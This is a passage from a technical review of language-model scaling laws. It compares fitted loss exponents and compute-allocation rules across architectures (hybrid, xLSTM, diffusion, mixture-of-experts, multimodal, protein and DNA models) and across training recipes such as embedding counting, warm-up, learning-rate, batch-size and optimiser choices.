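| DNA, recurrent (Mamba) | Approach 2 | 0.388 | 0.487 | 0.80 |
| Proteins, next-token prediction | Approach 2 | 0.578 | 0.422 | 1.37 |
| Proteins, masked prediction | Approach 2 | 0.776 | 0.230 | 3.37 |

Czech and colleagues calculated the last column as a/b. That ratio equals β/α only if compute is proportional to N times D, in which case a and b sum to 1. For the late-fusion model, they sum to 1.10. Its fitted exponents (α = 0.290, β = 0.338) give a β/α of 1.17, not 1.38.

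The two ordinary transformers trained on web text have a = 0.458 and a = 0.575. This difference is four times the gap between xLSTM and its transformer baseline. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the best tokens-per-parameter ratio grows by a factor of 1.8 under the first value and falls to about a third under the second. The two studies used different data, training recipes and fitting methods, any of which could explain the difference. Comparisons between architectures are therefore informative only within a study that trained both under the same conditions.

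### Recurrent and hybrid models

In a transformer, attention relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary, called the state, and updates it at each token, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. Hybrid models use both kinds of layer.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, a study led by the Allen Institute for AI, fitted the additive form to one architecture of each kind. The recurrent one uses Gated DeltaNet layers, and the hybrid has three of these layers for every attention layer. The team used the same data and optimiser settings throughout. For each architecture, they trained seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, once each. At 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, they copied the model, lowered the copy's learning rate to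 zero and recorded its final loss. The 35 results per architecture come from seven long runs, so they are less independent than results from 35 separate runs would be.

| | Transformer | Hybrid | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.252 | 0.226 | 0.183 |
| β | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.458 | 0.492 | 0.554 |
| R² | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The estimates of α fall as recurrence replaces attention, but their bootstrap intervals are wide and overlap, and Merrill and colleagues call the exponents statistically indistinguishable. The choice of ratios probably contributes to the uncertainty. Under the quick test by Kricheli and colleagues, with β = 0.22, these five ratios give a variance of 0.0095, below the required 0.0148.

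To compare the architectures more precisely, the team set both exponents to 0.22 for all three and refitted E, A and B. The data coefficient B was then 83.7 for the hybrid, 12% lower than the transformer's 94.9, and their 95% intervals did not overlap. E and A showed no clear difference. Under the formula, a k-fold cut in B reduces the tokens needed by a factor of k^(1/β), not k as the paper assumes, so the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same data term. This result depends on the shared exponents, because if the true exponents differ, some of that difference will show up in B.

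Merrill and colleagues then compared the fitted laws with full-scale runs. For a transformer and a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, each trained on more than 5 trillion tokens, the predicted losses were off by 0.28%. For a transformer with 32 billion parameters, trained with about 1,100 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the error was 1.69%, or 0.034 nats. This is small for such a long extrapolation, but it is more than the roughly 0.02 nats by which doubling the training data would lower the loss at that scale. The laws also predicted that a 7-billion-parameter hybrid would need 1.68 times fewer tokens than the transformer to reach a given loss. It actually matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a factor of 1.54. They did not fit a rival formula, so it is unclear whether a coupled law would have predicted these runs better or worse.

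Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared how transformers and xLSTMs scale. The xLSTM is a modern version of the LSTM, a recurrent network that was common in language processing before transformers. They trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They counted arithmetic operations in detail because the usual estimate of 6ND leaves out attention, where the two architectures differ most.

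On the equal-compute runs, the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer at each budget, although its allocation exponent was slightly smaller. Beck and colleagues attribute the larger size to xLSTM's recurrent operation, which needs less compute and so leaves more for additional layers and width. They also varied the context length, the number of tokens the model processes at once, from 2,048 to 16,384. As the context grew, the best transformer became much smaller, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size. The best N for a transformer therefore depends on context length, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't include. Context length affects the compute needed for training, so at long context lengths even a perfect formula for the loss would give the wrong split between N and D if combined with C = 6ND.

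The team fitted the coupled law, with its exponent k left free, to a separate set of 31 transformers and 35 xLSTM models with 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter. It fitted clearly better than the additive form. The best k for xLSTM was between 0.24 and 0.26, depending on how the fit penalised errors, with α around 0.7 and β around 0.66. When k is below 1, extra parameters lower the loss more if there is more data. With one set of the team's constants, growing an xLSTM model from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats at 20 billion tokens and by about 0.14 at 2 trillion.

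This is evidence against additivity, but Beck and colleagues compared the formulas only on the runs used for fitting, where an extra constant can't make the fit worse. They also used larger batches and lower learning rates for the larger models in this set. They avoided this in their equal-compute experiments because they had found that changing the batch size with the model size shifted the losses. Some of the apparent interaction between N and D could therefore be an effect of batch size. Their k is also far from the 0.77 that Videau and colleagues found for the Chinchilla runs, although both are below 1.

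### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion language models instead learn to restore corrupted text, in which tokens have been replaced by blanks (masked diffusion) or by random wrong tokens (uniform diffusion). They generate text by starting from pure noise and restoring it over several steps. Their training loss is an upper bound on the usual loss, so it isn't directly comparable with the loss of autoregressive models.

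The largest exponent for text in the table comes from *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025), although the collection by Czech and colleagues credits it to another team. The study used 510 runs, covering five model sizes from 25 million to 570 million parameters and five mixtures of masked and uniform noise. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.566 for masked diffusion and 0.589 for uniform diffusion, each with an interval of about ±0.02. With uniform diffusion, then, the best model for ten times the compute is 3.9 times as large and trains on 2.6 times as many tokens.

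von Rütte and colleagues conclude that diffusion models need relatively more parameters than autoregressive ones, for which they cite exponents between 0.46 and 0.52. The comparison is weak because they trained no autoregressive baseline. Two other teams studied masked diffusion and got 0.514 and 0.634. The second of these teams also trained autoregressive models and got 0.644, almost the same as for diffusion. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* is a newer study with a closely matched baseline. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes autoregressive models that keep the component diffusion models use to track the noise level, with its input set to zero, so that the parameter counts agree.

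Von Rütte and colleagues also tried Approach 3 but abandoned it as unreliable, reporting that the additive formula did not fit their data well. They don't describe how it failed. The poor fit could reflect a real interaction between model size and data, but they also took their losses from the middle of runs with a constant learning rate, and the search for the constants may have been unstable. Their fitted law for the best loss at each compute budget accurately predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 10 billion parameters, at up to 50 times the compute of the original runs. This is little evidence about how the loss depends on N and D separately, because the law covers only the best loss at each budget.

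### Proteins and DNA

A protein language model treats each amino acid in a protein as a token. The highest β/α in the table, 3.37, comes from a protein model that Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained to fill in masked amino acids. For models they trained to predict the next amino acid, β/α was 1.37. If compute grew a thousandfold, the best tokens-per-parameter ratio would fall about 43-fold for masked prediction and about threefold for next-token prediction. Both kinds of model were trained on protein sequences, so the training objective matters a great deal here. Masking alone doesn't seem to explain the high value, since masked diffusion on text gives a β/α of only about 1.3.

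The DNA study compared a transformer with three alternatives, and the exponent a ranged from 0.388 for the recurrent Mamba to 0.552 for the transformer. Czech and colleagues extracted these exponents from the data behind a figure. The differences are hard to trust because the two exponents add up to 0.875 for Mamba and 1.10 for the transformer instead of 1. Either the operation counts differ from 6ND or the fits are noisy, and an error of 0.1 would account for most of the gap between the architectures.

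### Mixture-of-experts models

A standard, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some blocks of each layer with several alternatives, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. Its size is therefore measured in two ways. The number of active parameters, N_act, determines the compute per token, and the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. Both affect how much the model can learn.

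Neither number can stand in for N in the Chinchilla formula. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained a model with 32 experts that had 321 million active parameters and 5 billion in total. For 16 billion training tokens, their fitted formula gives it a loss of 2.61 nats. A dense model with 321 million parameters gets 2.76, and a dense model with 5 billion gets 2.42. The formula that produces these numbers, rewritten here in Chinchilla's notation with M for the number of experts, is

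L = E + A·M̂^δ/N_act^(α + γ·ln M̂) + B·M̂^ω/D^(β + ζ·ln M̂).

M̂ is a smoothed version of M that equals 2.07 for a dense model, rises almost one for one with the number of experts at first, and levels off towards 290. The two constants that define it bring the total number of constants to 11. The floor E doesn't depend on the number of experts, because the team attributes it to the data, but everything else does. The team let the exponents vary with the number of experts because earlier studies had found that the advantage of experts shrinks as the model grows and increases with more data.

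The table shows the fitted values for three expert counts. The last two columns come from the best configurations the team calculated for each budget.

| Experts | A | α | B | β | a | Best tokens per active parameter, 10^20 operations | Same, 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.4 | 0.182 | 54.0 | 0.197 | 0.52 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 0.168 | 119.9 | 0.234 | 0.58 | 17 | 8.0 |
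| 32 | 16.5 | 0.156 | 234.7 | 0.265 | 0.63 | 37 | 11 |

Both exponents therefore depend on the number of experts. Going from one expert to 32 raises β by a third and lowers α by a seventh. The number of experts interacts with both N_act and D, so the loss is not a sum of separate terms for the three variables. For any fixed number of experts, however, the formula reduces to the additive form, with no interaction between N_act and D. Ludziejewski and colleagues assumed this additive form and did not test it.

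They fitted the formula to more than 280 results on FineWeb-Edu, with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, 1 to 32 experts and 500 million to 80 billion training tokens. They tuned the learning rate for different model sizes and numbers of experts, since models with more experts needed lower rates. They held out the 30 runs with the lowest loss, on which the root-mean-square error was 0.0039 nats and the largest error was 0.018 nats. These errors are very small, but the test was not fully independent, because they chose among fits from different starting points by the lowest combined error on the training and held-out runs.

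A second check compared the joint formula with separate additive fits for each number of experts, which have far more freedom. The separate fits did only slightly better on the training runs (0.0059 against 0.0062) and slightly worse on the held-out ones (0.0041 against 0.0039). This is good evidence that the joint formula captures the effect of the number of experts. It doesn't test additivity in N_act and D, because the joint formula and the separate fits both assume it. The team found that the fit got worse for some heavily undertrained and overtrained models, where an interaction would be easiest to see.

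Other mixture-of-experts laws add different variables. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, bases its law on 446 experiments and uses five variables: training tokens, total parameters, active parameters, the number of active experts and the share of experts that are always on. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) lists further laws that include the size of each expert or describe how to convert a dense model into a mixture of experts. It also analyzes theoretically when extra experts mainly change the constants rather than the exponents, so it remains unclear how widely the shift that Ludziejewski and colleagues measured applies.

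### Models of images and text

Native multimodal models learn from several kinds of data from the start of training. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models with 0.3 billion to 4 billion active parameters on images and text, and fitted the additive form. Their early-fusion models process words and image patches together in a single transformer, while their late-fusion models first process the images in a separate network.

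The dense early-fusion models behaved much like text models, with α = 0.301 and β = 0.335. Shukor and colleagues also fitted the loss separately on plain text, image captions and documents that mix the two. The loss floor ranged from 1.57 nats for captions to 2.22 for text, but α stayed between 0.297 and 0.311 and β between 0.338 and 0.339. Changing the training mixture had more effect on α, which ranged from 0.253 to 0.328. They compared their results with the published Chinchilla constants and concluded that multimodal models should be somewhat larger than text models (a = 0.526 against 0.46). But the converged refit of the Chinchilla runs gives a = 0.51, which removes most of the difference.

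The late-fusion models had similar fitted exponents but a higher allocation exponent of 0.636. Their training compute includes that of the separate image network, so the rule a = β/(α+β) doesn't apply to them.

The mixture-of-experts version is the exception, with α = 0.710 and β = 0.372. These models reached lower losses than the dense ones for the same compute, yet their fitted floor is 0.25 nats higher on the same test data. If both fitted floors were correct, the dense models would overtake them at a large enough scale, which seems unlikely. The higher floor and larger α may offset each other, as in the refits of the Chinchilla runs. The mixture-of-experts β/α, the lowest in the table, is therefore one of the least certain.

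*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) gives separate equal-compute curves for language and vision data in a model that also generates images. The best size of a dense model grew as compute to the power 0.47 for the language loss but only 0.37 for the vision loss, so a single network has a different optimal size for each. By the paper's extrapolation, the amount of vision data needed relative to language data grows 14-fold as the model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. A mixture of experts halved the gap between the exponents, to 0.41 for language and 0.36 for vision.

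In both multimodal studies, adding experts lowered the allocation exponent for active parameters, whereas in the text study by Ludziejewski and colleagues it rose from 0.52 to 0.63. The setups differ in several ways, and it is not known which difference matters. Ludziejewski and colleagues used large experts and activated one per token, while *Beyond Language Modeling* used many small active experts. A developer who took the exponent from the wrong study would shift the split of compute between parameters and training tokens in the wrong direction.

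The language part of a multimodal model may be more stable than these comparisons suggest. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reports nearly the same scaling law for text loss in matched training runs with and without the visual content.

### What the range of β/α implies

The range of β/α is wide, from about 0.55 to over 3, partly because the ratio equals a/(1 − a), which grows ever faster as a approaches 1. An error of 0.02 in a changes the ratio by 0.08 if a is 0.5 and by about 0.4 if a is 0.776. The values of a range from 0.36 to 0.78, and most of the text models lie between 0.46 and 0.59.

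Fits with similar allocation exponents can also have very different constants. The refitted Chinchilla runs, the plain-text results of Shukor and colleagues and the dense models of Ludziejewski and colleagues all give a between 0.51 and 0.53. Their values of α are 0.35, 0.31 and 0.18 respectively, so doubling the parameters removes 21% of the size term in the first case and 12% in the last. The constants can differ even when the dataset is the same. Lovelace and colleagues, like Ludziejewski and colleagues, fitted the additive form to dense transformers trained on FineWeb-Edu, but their α and β (0.362 and 0.459) are about twice as large. The constants don't carry over between studies, and it is often impossible to say how much of the change is due to the architecture.

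None of this shows whether the size and data terms add, because allocation exponents don't depend on k. Among the studies that fitted a loss formula, Merrill et al., Shukor et al. and Ludziejewski et al. each used the additive form or an extension of it and did not try a coupled form. Beck et al. tried both and preferred the coupled form. Czech et al. acknowledge that their analysis assumes the additive form and cite Schaeffer et al. as evidence for it, but Schaeffer et al. did not compare it with another form.

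Several teams could make the comparison with models they have already trained. Ludziejewski and colleagues, for instance, trained dense models of seven sizes between 79 million and 1.1 billion parameters, each on 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. They could therefore check whether a larger model's advantage stays the same as the data grows.

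## Across training recipes

Teams training the same architecture on the same text can still choose different optimisers (the rules that turn errors on each batch of text into corrections to the parameters), learning rates, learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and weight decays. The additive formula has no term for any of these choices, so they can change the predicted loss only through the five constants. Differences in these choices and in how researchers count parameters explain most of the field's best-known disagreement, between the 2020 and 2022 advice on how to allocate compute.

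### Retracing the 2020 exponent

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5. With 0.73, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls to about a third of its value with every tenfold increase in compute, and with 0.5 the ratio stays constant. Kaplan and colleagues' runs gave 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73 because their batches were too large for the smaller models.

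Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, started from Kaplan and colleagues' choices and changed them step by step. They trained transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs on the web datasets RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. For each of 12 compute budgets, up to 2.6 × 10^19 operations, they found the lowest point of the equal-compute curve by interpolating between runs instead of fitting a parabola. The table's last two columns are for RefinedWeb, and the final one extrapolates to Chinchilla's budget.

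| Recipe | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' choices | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay as well, no tuning | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 | 183 billion |
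| Tuned optimiser settings, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 | 77 billion |

When Kaplan and colleagues counted compute, they left out the last layer of the language model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. That layer accounts for about 10% of the compute of the larger models in Porian and colleagues' set and about 90% for the smallest. Leaving it out makes small models look smaller than they are and seem to use less compute than they do, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute.

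Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps of 524,288 tokens for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At the smallest budget, a model with 5 million parameters processes only about 420 million tokens, so it never finishes warming up. Small models do better if they train for longer than would otherwise be best, to get past this period. After that, the best number of tokens grows slowly with compute, and most extra compute goes into parameters. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warm-up with one whose length in tokens equals the model's number of parameters.

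Porian and colleagues then tested Hoffmann and colleagues' own explanation by matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, which only lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571. Tuning the optimiser had a larger effect. With batches of 524,288 tokens, the best small models train for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size on models of up to 108 million parameters and fitted power laws to the results. They also changed β2, which sets how long the AdamW optimiser averages squared gradients, because the usual value of 0.95 worked badly with small batches. With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent fell to 0.497, and the extrapolated best size came within 15% of Chinchilla's.

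A constant learning rate gives the right split of compute between model size and training tokens, so a team can use low-compute constant-rate runs to choose a model size. Decaying the learning rate lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit persisted at larger budgets. Constants fitted to the constant-rate runs will therefore forecast too high a loss for a final run with decay.

The 2020 recipe raised the loss mostly at small scale. Shortening its warm-up and tuning its optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at low compute but made little difference at the highest budgets. Because this excess loss shrinks with scale, it makes the loss appear to fall faster than it really does. In the tuned runs, the best loss at each budget followed a constant plus a power law of compute. A 901-million-parameter model trained with about three times the largest budget reached 2.943 nats, close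 to that trend. Trends fitted to the other recipes extrapolated poorly. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good tuning. But the constant in the tuned fit was still unsettled, falling from 2.01 nats to 1.68 when they added two more measurements.

On OpenWebText2, Porian and colleagues found a lower exponent than DeepSeek's 0.578. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated data, since the collection has only about 30 billion tokens.

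### Leaving out the embedding table

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained the same disagreement mainly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding table as part of a model's size. If a model keeps its proportions as it grows, the table grows with its width, and the remaining parameters grow with the cube of the width. Writing n for the count without embeddings, the total is then

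N = n + ω·n^(1/3).

Pearce and Song fitted this to the sizes of the Chinchilla models and got ω of about 47,500 and a power of 0.34, close to one third. Embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters and under 5% of one with a billion.

Now suppose that the additive form is exactly right when N is the total. Rewriting the size term in terms of n gives

A/(n + ω·n^(1/3))^α.

This is a curve on logarithmic axes, with a slope of α/3 for very small models, where the cube-root part dominates, and α for very large ones. With the refitted Chinchilla value of α = 0.348, the slope is 0.16 at 1 million non-embedding parameters, 0.23 at 10 million and 0.34 at 1 billion. A researcher who counts only non-embedding parameters and works at small scale will therefore fit too small an α, which makes the allocation exponent a = β/(α+β) too large.

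Pearce and Song used the additive formula to generate artificial losses for 20 model sizes, from about 800 to 1.6 billion non-embedding parameters, the range covered in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study. They then found the best size at each compute budget, counting as Kaplan and colleagues did. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.74 with the published Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones.

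The same simulation explains why the 2020 law had no floor. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best loss falls as compute to the power −0.057, without subtracting a constant. Fitting a power law without a floor to the simulated losses gave exponents of −0.066 to −0.069, although the formula that generated those losses has a floor of 1.7 to 1.8 nats. At small scale, and with embeddings excluded from the compute count, the power law fits so well that the data show no sign of a missing constant.

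Pearce and Song also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The allocation exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing how they set the learning rate had a smaller effect, giving exponents from 0.46 to 0.58. The 0.58 came from using a single untuned learning rate for every model.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe these results as a change in α from 0.135 without embeddings to 0.366 with them. They describe Porian and colleagues' correction for the last layer as a change from 0.072 to 0.152. Neither original paper reports fitting α this way. The figures match those obtained by holding β at 0.366 and converting the allocation exponents, which are 0.73 and 0.50 in the first case and 0.835 and 0.706 in the second. The same conversion would give 0.13 and 0.38 for Pearce and Song's own measurements of 0.74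 and 0.49. These values of α are useful for judging the size of the effect, but they assume that the data term stays the same.

The two explanations give different weight to the missing parameters. Porian and colleagues attribute 0.13 of a total drop of 0.34 to the last layer, and about 0.10 each to the warm-up and tuning. Pearce and Song attribute nearly everything to the missing parameters, partly because they started from 0.73, which already includes Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size. They also trained models so small that embeddings dominate, and they did not examine the warm-up. Porian and colleagues' account is probably more accurate for models of more than a few million parameters.

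Neither study tests whether the size and data terms add. Pearce and Song assume that they do, and Porian and colleagues estimate only the best model sizes, which could be the same under a law in which the two terms interact.

### The lowest loss over all recipes

A model of a given size trained on a given number of tokens can end with many different losses, depending on the recipe. For L(N,D) to mean anything, a team must say which loss it intends. Porian and colleagues define the ideal as the loss of the best architecture of size N with the best training method that uses D tokens. In practice a team uses one recipe that it hopes is close to the best. If L\* is the lowest loss over all recipes, each measured loss is

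L(N,D) = L\*(N,D) + excess(N,D),

where the excess is the cost of imperfect settings. If the excess is the same for every run, it ends up in the floor and does little harm. If it varies with N and D, the fit can't distinguish it from a real effect of scale.

The difficulty is that the best settings depend on N and D. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, measured how, in the largest public study of the question. The team, from StepFun and Fudan University, trained 3,700 models, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. They took seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and five amounts of data from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens, and tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes at each combination. The result, known as Step Law, is

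best learning rate = 1.79·D^0.307/N^0.713

best batch size = 0.58·D^0.571 tokens.

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table. The best learning rate falls by a factor of about seven as N grows from 60 million to 1 billion, and rises by a factor of about three as the training data grows from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. Over the same range of data, the best batch size grows from about 120,000 to 1.1 million tokens. It barely depends on N.

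For fixed N and D, the loss had a single, flat minimum, so small errors in either setting raised it only slightly. At a held-out combination of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.1% of the best found. Earlier rules, including those of Kaplan and colleagues, DeepSeek, and Porian and colleagues, were off by 0.4% to 0.95%. On a loss near 2 nats, 0.95% is about 0.02 nats, slightly more than the gain from doubling Chinchilla's training data under the refitted constants.

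Step Law depends on the training recipe. The usual schedule lowers the learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of training. Li and colleagues lowered it to a fixed, very small value, and found that the usual schedule makes the best peak rate look lower than it is. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026), which tested models below 59 million parameters, argues that comparing Step Law's predictions with measured optima is meaningless unless the optimiser and schedule are fixed. The same paper describes an alternative, μP, which scales the initial parameters and learning rates with network width. Under μP, the best learning rate hardly changes with width, so researchers can tune a small model and reuse the settings. Li and colleagues say μP gives no guidance on batch size or the amount of data.

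### How a fixed learning rate creates an interaction

Many scaling studies use one learning rate for all runs, or tune it for model size alone. Step Law makes it possible to work out what this does to the fit. Suppose that L\* is exactly additive, and that the excess loss grows with the square of the error in the logarithm of the learning rate η:

excess = c·(ln η − ln η\*)².

By Step Law, ln η\* falls by 0.713 for each unit of ln N and rises by 0.307 for each unit of ln D. If η is the same for every run, expanding the square gives terms in ln N alone, terms in ln D alone, and the product

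−2c·0.713·0.307·ln N·ln D = −0.44c·ln N·ln D.

The terms in size alone or data alone bend the corresponding curves, which changes the fitted exponents and the floor. The product term is an interaction between size and data. It is negative, so a larger model's advantage appears to increase with the amount of data, as in a coupled law with k below 1.

The effect can be large. If a twofold error in the learning rate costs 0.01 nats, then c is about 0.02. The measured advantage of a 1-billion-parameter model over a 60-million-parameter one would then be 0.10 nats larger at 100 billion tokens than at 2 billion, even though the lowest possible losses are additive. This value of c is illustrative, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on it. If the true law had k above 1, the false interaction would have the opposite sign to the real one and could hide it. The four-run test for additivity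 therefore requires tuning the learning rate separately for each run.

The same reasoning applies to Porian and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each model size at 20 tokens per parameter and used them at every ratio. At that ratio, Step Law implies that the best learning rate falls as N to the power −0.41, and they found −0.36, which is reasonably close. The settings get worse as the ratio moves away from 20 in either direction, which favours finding a best ratio near 20. They acknowledge this risk and argue that the effect is small, which agrees with a rough estimate. At five times the tuned ratio, the learning rate is off by a factor of 1.6, which raises the loss by about 0.005 nats with the same c. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, missing the best ratio by a factor of five at 10^19 operations raises the loss by about 0.05 nats even without this error.

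### Batch size and the data term

The number of training tokens is the batch size M, in tokens, times the number of steps K. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives each of these its own term:

L = E + A/N^α + B₁/M^μ + B₂/K^γ.

For a fixed D = MK, larger batches reduce the third term and increase the fourth. Minimising their sum gives a best batch size proportional to D^(γ/(μ+γ)), which doesn't depend on N. Putting this back into the formula merges the last two terms into a single power of D with exponent

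τ = μγ/(μ+γ).

This law becomes the additive form when every run uses its best batch size, which supports fitting the formula to the lowest loss across recipes.

The result changes with other batch policies. If every run has the same batch size M₀, then K = D/M₀ and the law is still a sum, but the floor rises by B₁/M₀^μ and the data exponent becomes γ, which is always larger than τ. Schaipp's fitted values imply μ of about 0.14 and γ of about 0.18, so the data exponent would be 0.18 with a fixed batch size and 0.08 with the best one. Two teams with identical models and text could therefore report data exponents that differ by about a factor of two because one kept the batch size fixed and the other used the best one for each run.

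If the batch size grows with the model, for example as N^p, the last term becomes proportional to (N^p/D)^γ. This term depends on both N and D, so the loss is no longer additive. The interaction again has the same sign as when k is below 1, so the larger batches that Beck and colleagues used for larger xLSTM models could have produced part of the interaction they found.

Schaipp fitted the three-term law to 246 of the Step Law results, taking the best learning rate for each combination of N, M and K. The fit gave a best batch size of 0.667·D^0.566, almost the same as Step Law's. Using only two batch sizes for each combination of N and D, which takes 28% as many runs, still gave almost the same result. Fitting a power law directly to the best batch sizes was very unstable with so few runs. Letting the constants differ between model sizes improved the fit but slightly worsened predictions for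 longer, held-out runs. The law predicted the loss itself much less well, especially at the largest and smallest amounts of data.

The constants show how much the choice of formula matters. Each value in the table is an average over five fits to the Step Law runs.

| Constant | Additive form, best batch sizes | Three-term law, reduced to additive form |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.26 | 0.0 |
| A | 23.8 | 12.6 |
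| α | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| B | 4,885 | 9.16 |
| Data exponent | 0.336 | 0.079 |
| Allocation exponent a | 0.67 | 0.37 |

Both columns describe the same models, but the first implies that most extra compute should go into parameters and the second that most should go into tokens. A floor of zero is impossible for natural text. Schaipp concludes that the three-term law is not the most reliable tool for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. When Schaipp fitted the law to a second set of runs, from the OpenEuroLLM consortium, E, A and α were again quite different.

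### Weight decay and the published batch rules

Bergsma and colleagues studied batch size together with weight decay in *Power Lines* (2025). According to Kricheli and colleagues' summary, the best values of both follow power laws in the tokens-per-parameter ratio. Training at a single ratio therefore can't separate the effect of scale from that of the recipe. If the ratio varies, a constant weight decay, like a fixed learning rate, makes the excess loss depend on D/N, and any such dependence other than a plain logarithm mixes D and N. Weight decay can also move the floor. In Lovelace and colleagues' single-pass runs, it shifted the fitted value by almost a nat.

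Published batch-size rules also differ more as runs get longer. Schaipp converted several to functions of D. The table shows their values for two amounts of data, assuming sequences of 2,048 tokens for the *Power Lines* rule, which depends on sequence length.

| Rule | Best batch, 100 billion tokens | Best batch, 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step Law, 0.58·D^0.571 | 1.1 million | 15 million |
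| *Power Lines*, 62.7·D^0.383 | 1.0 million | 6 million |
| DeepSeek, 0.086·D^0.688 | 3.2 million | 76 million |

The batch-size rules agree to within a factor of about three at 100 billion tokens, where searches are practical, but differ by a factor of 13 at 10 trillion. Schaipp estimates that batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5% of the compute, so not all of these rules can be close to the best at 10 trillion tokens.

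### Changing the optimiser

Almost all the scaling studies described so far used AdamW, which scales each parameter's correction according to the size of its recent ones. Several newer optimisers treat whole matrices of parameters together. Muon and Scion reshape each correction so that it is about equally strong in all directions, while Shampoo and SOAP use estimates of how the loss curves. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) compared these five optimisers in over 250 runs, on two model families trained on different web datasets. The models had about 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and trained at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The team tuned all settings on the smallest model, then only the learning rate for each larger size, and used the same batch size in every run.

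They first fitted the additive form separately for each optimiser. The table gives the constants and their standard deviations across refits that each leave out one run. The last column is calculated from α and β.

| Optimiser | A | α | B | β | E | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4,966 (4,612) | 0.49 | 1,084 (453) | 0.38 | 2.11 | 0.44 |
| Muon | 1,148 (133) | 0.40 | 110 (80) | 0.27 | 1.90 | 0.40 |
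| Scion | 449 (541) | 0.34 | 58 (28) | 0.24 | 1.80 | 0.41 |
| Shampoo | 3,580 (4,024) | 0.46 | 96 (973) | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.37 |
| SOAP | 2,175 (4,723) | 0.44 | 75 (83) | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.37 |

Volkova and colleagues show that it is unsafe to take the fitted constants literally. On a literal reading, AdamW has the best exponents, so its loss above the floor shrinks fastest, but its floor is the highest, so at very large scale its loss would be higher than all the others. Leaving out a single run shifted A and α together, and B and β together, while the predicted losses barely changed, as in the refits of the Chinchilla runs. The range of N and D was too narrow to separate the constants, and the chosen ratios fail Kricheli and colleagues' test. The floors also differ by 0.31 nats, which the entropy of the text can't explain.

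Their remedy is to fit all five constants to the AdamW runs and then keep them fixed. Each other optimiser gets only two new constants:

L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β.

A ρ_D of 2 means the optimiser gets as much out of one token as AdamW gets out of two, and ρ_N is the equivalent measure for parameters. ρ_N was between 0.95 and 1.02 for all four optimisers, so nearly all the difference was in data efficiency.

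| Optimiser | ρ_D, OLMo models | ρ_D, Llama-style models |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 |

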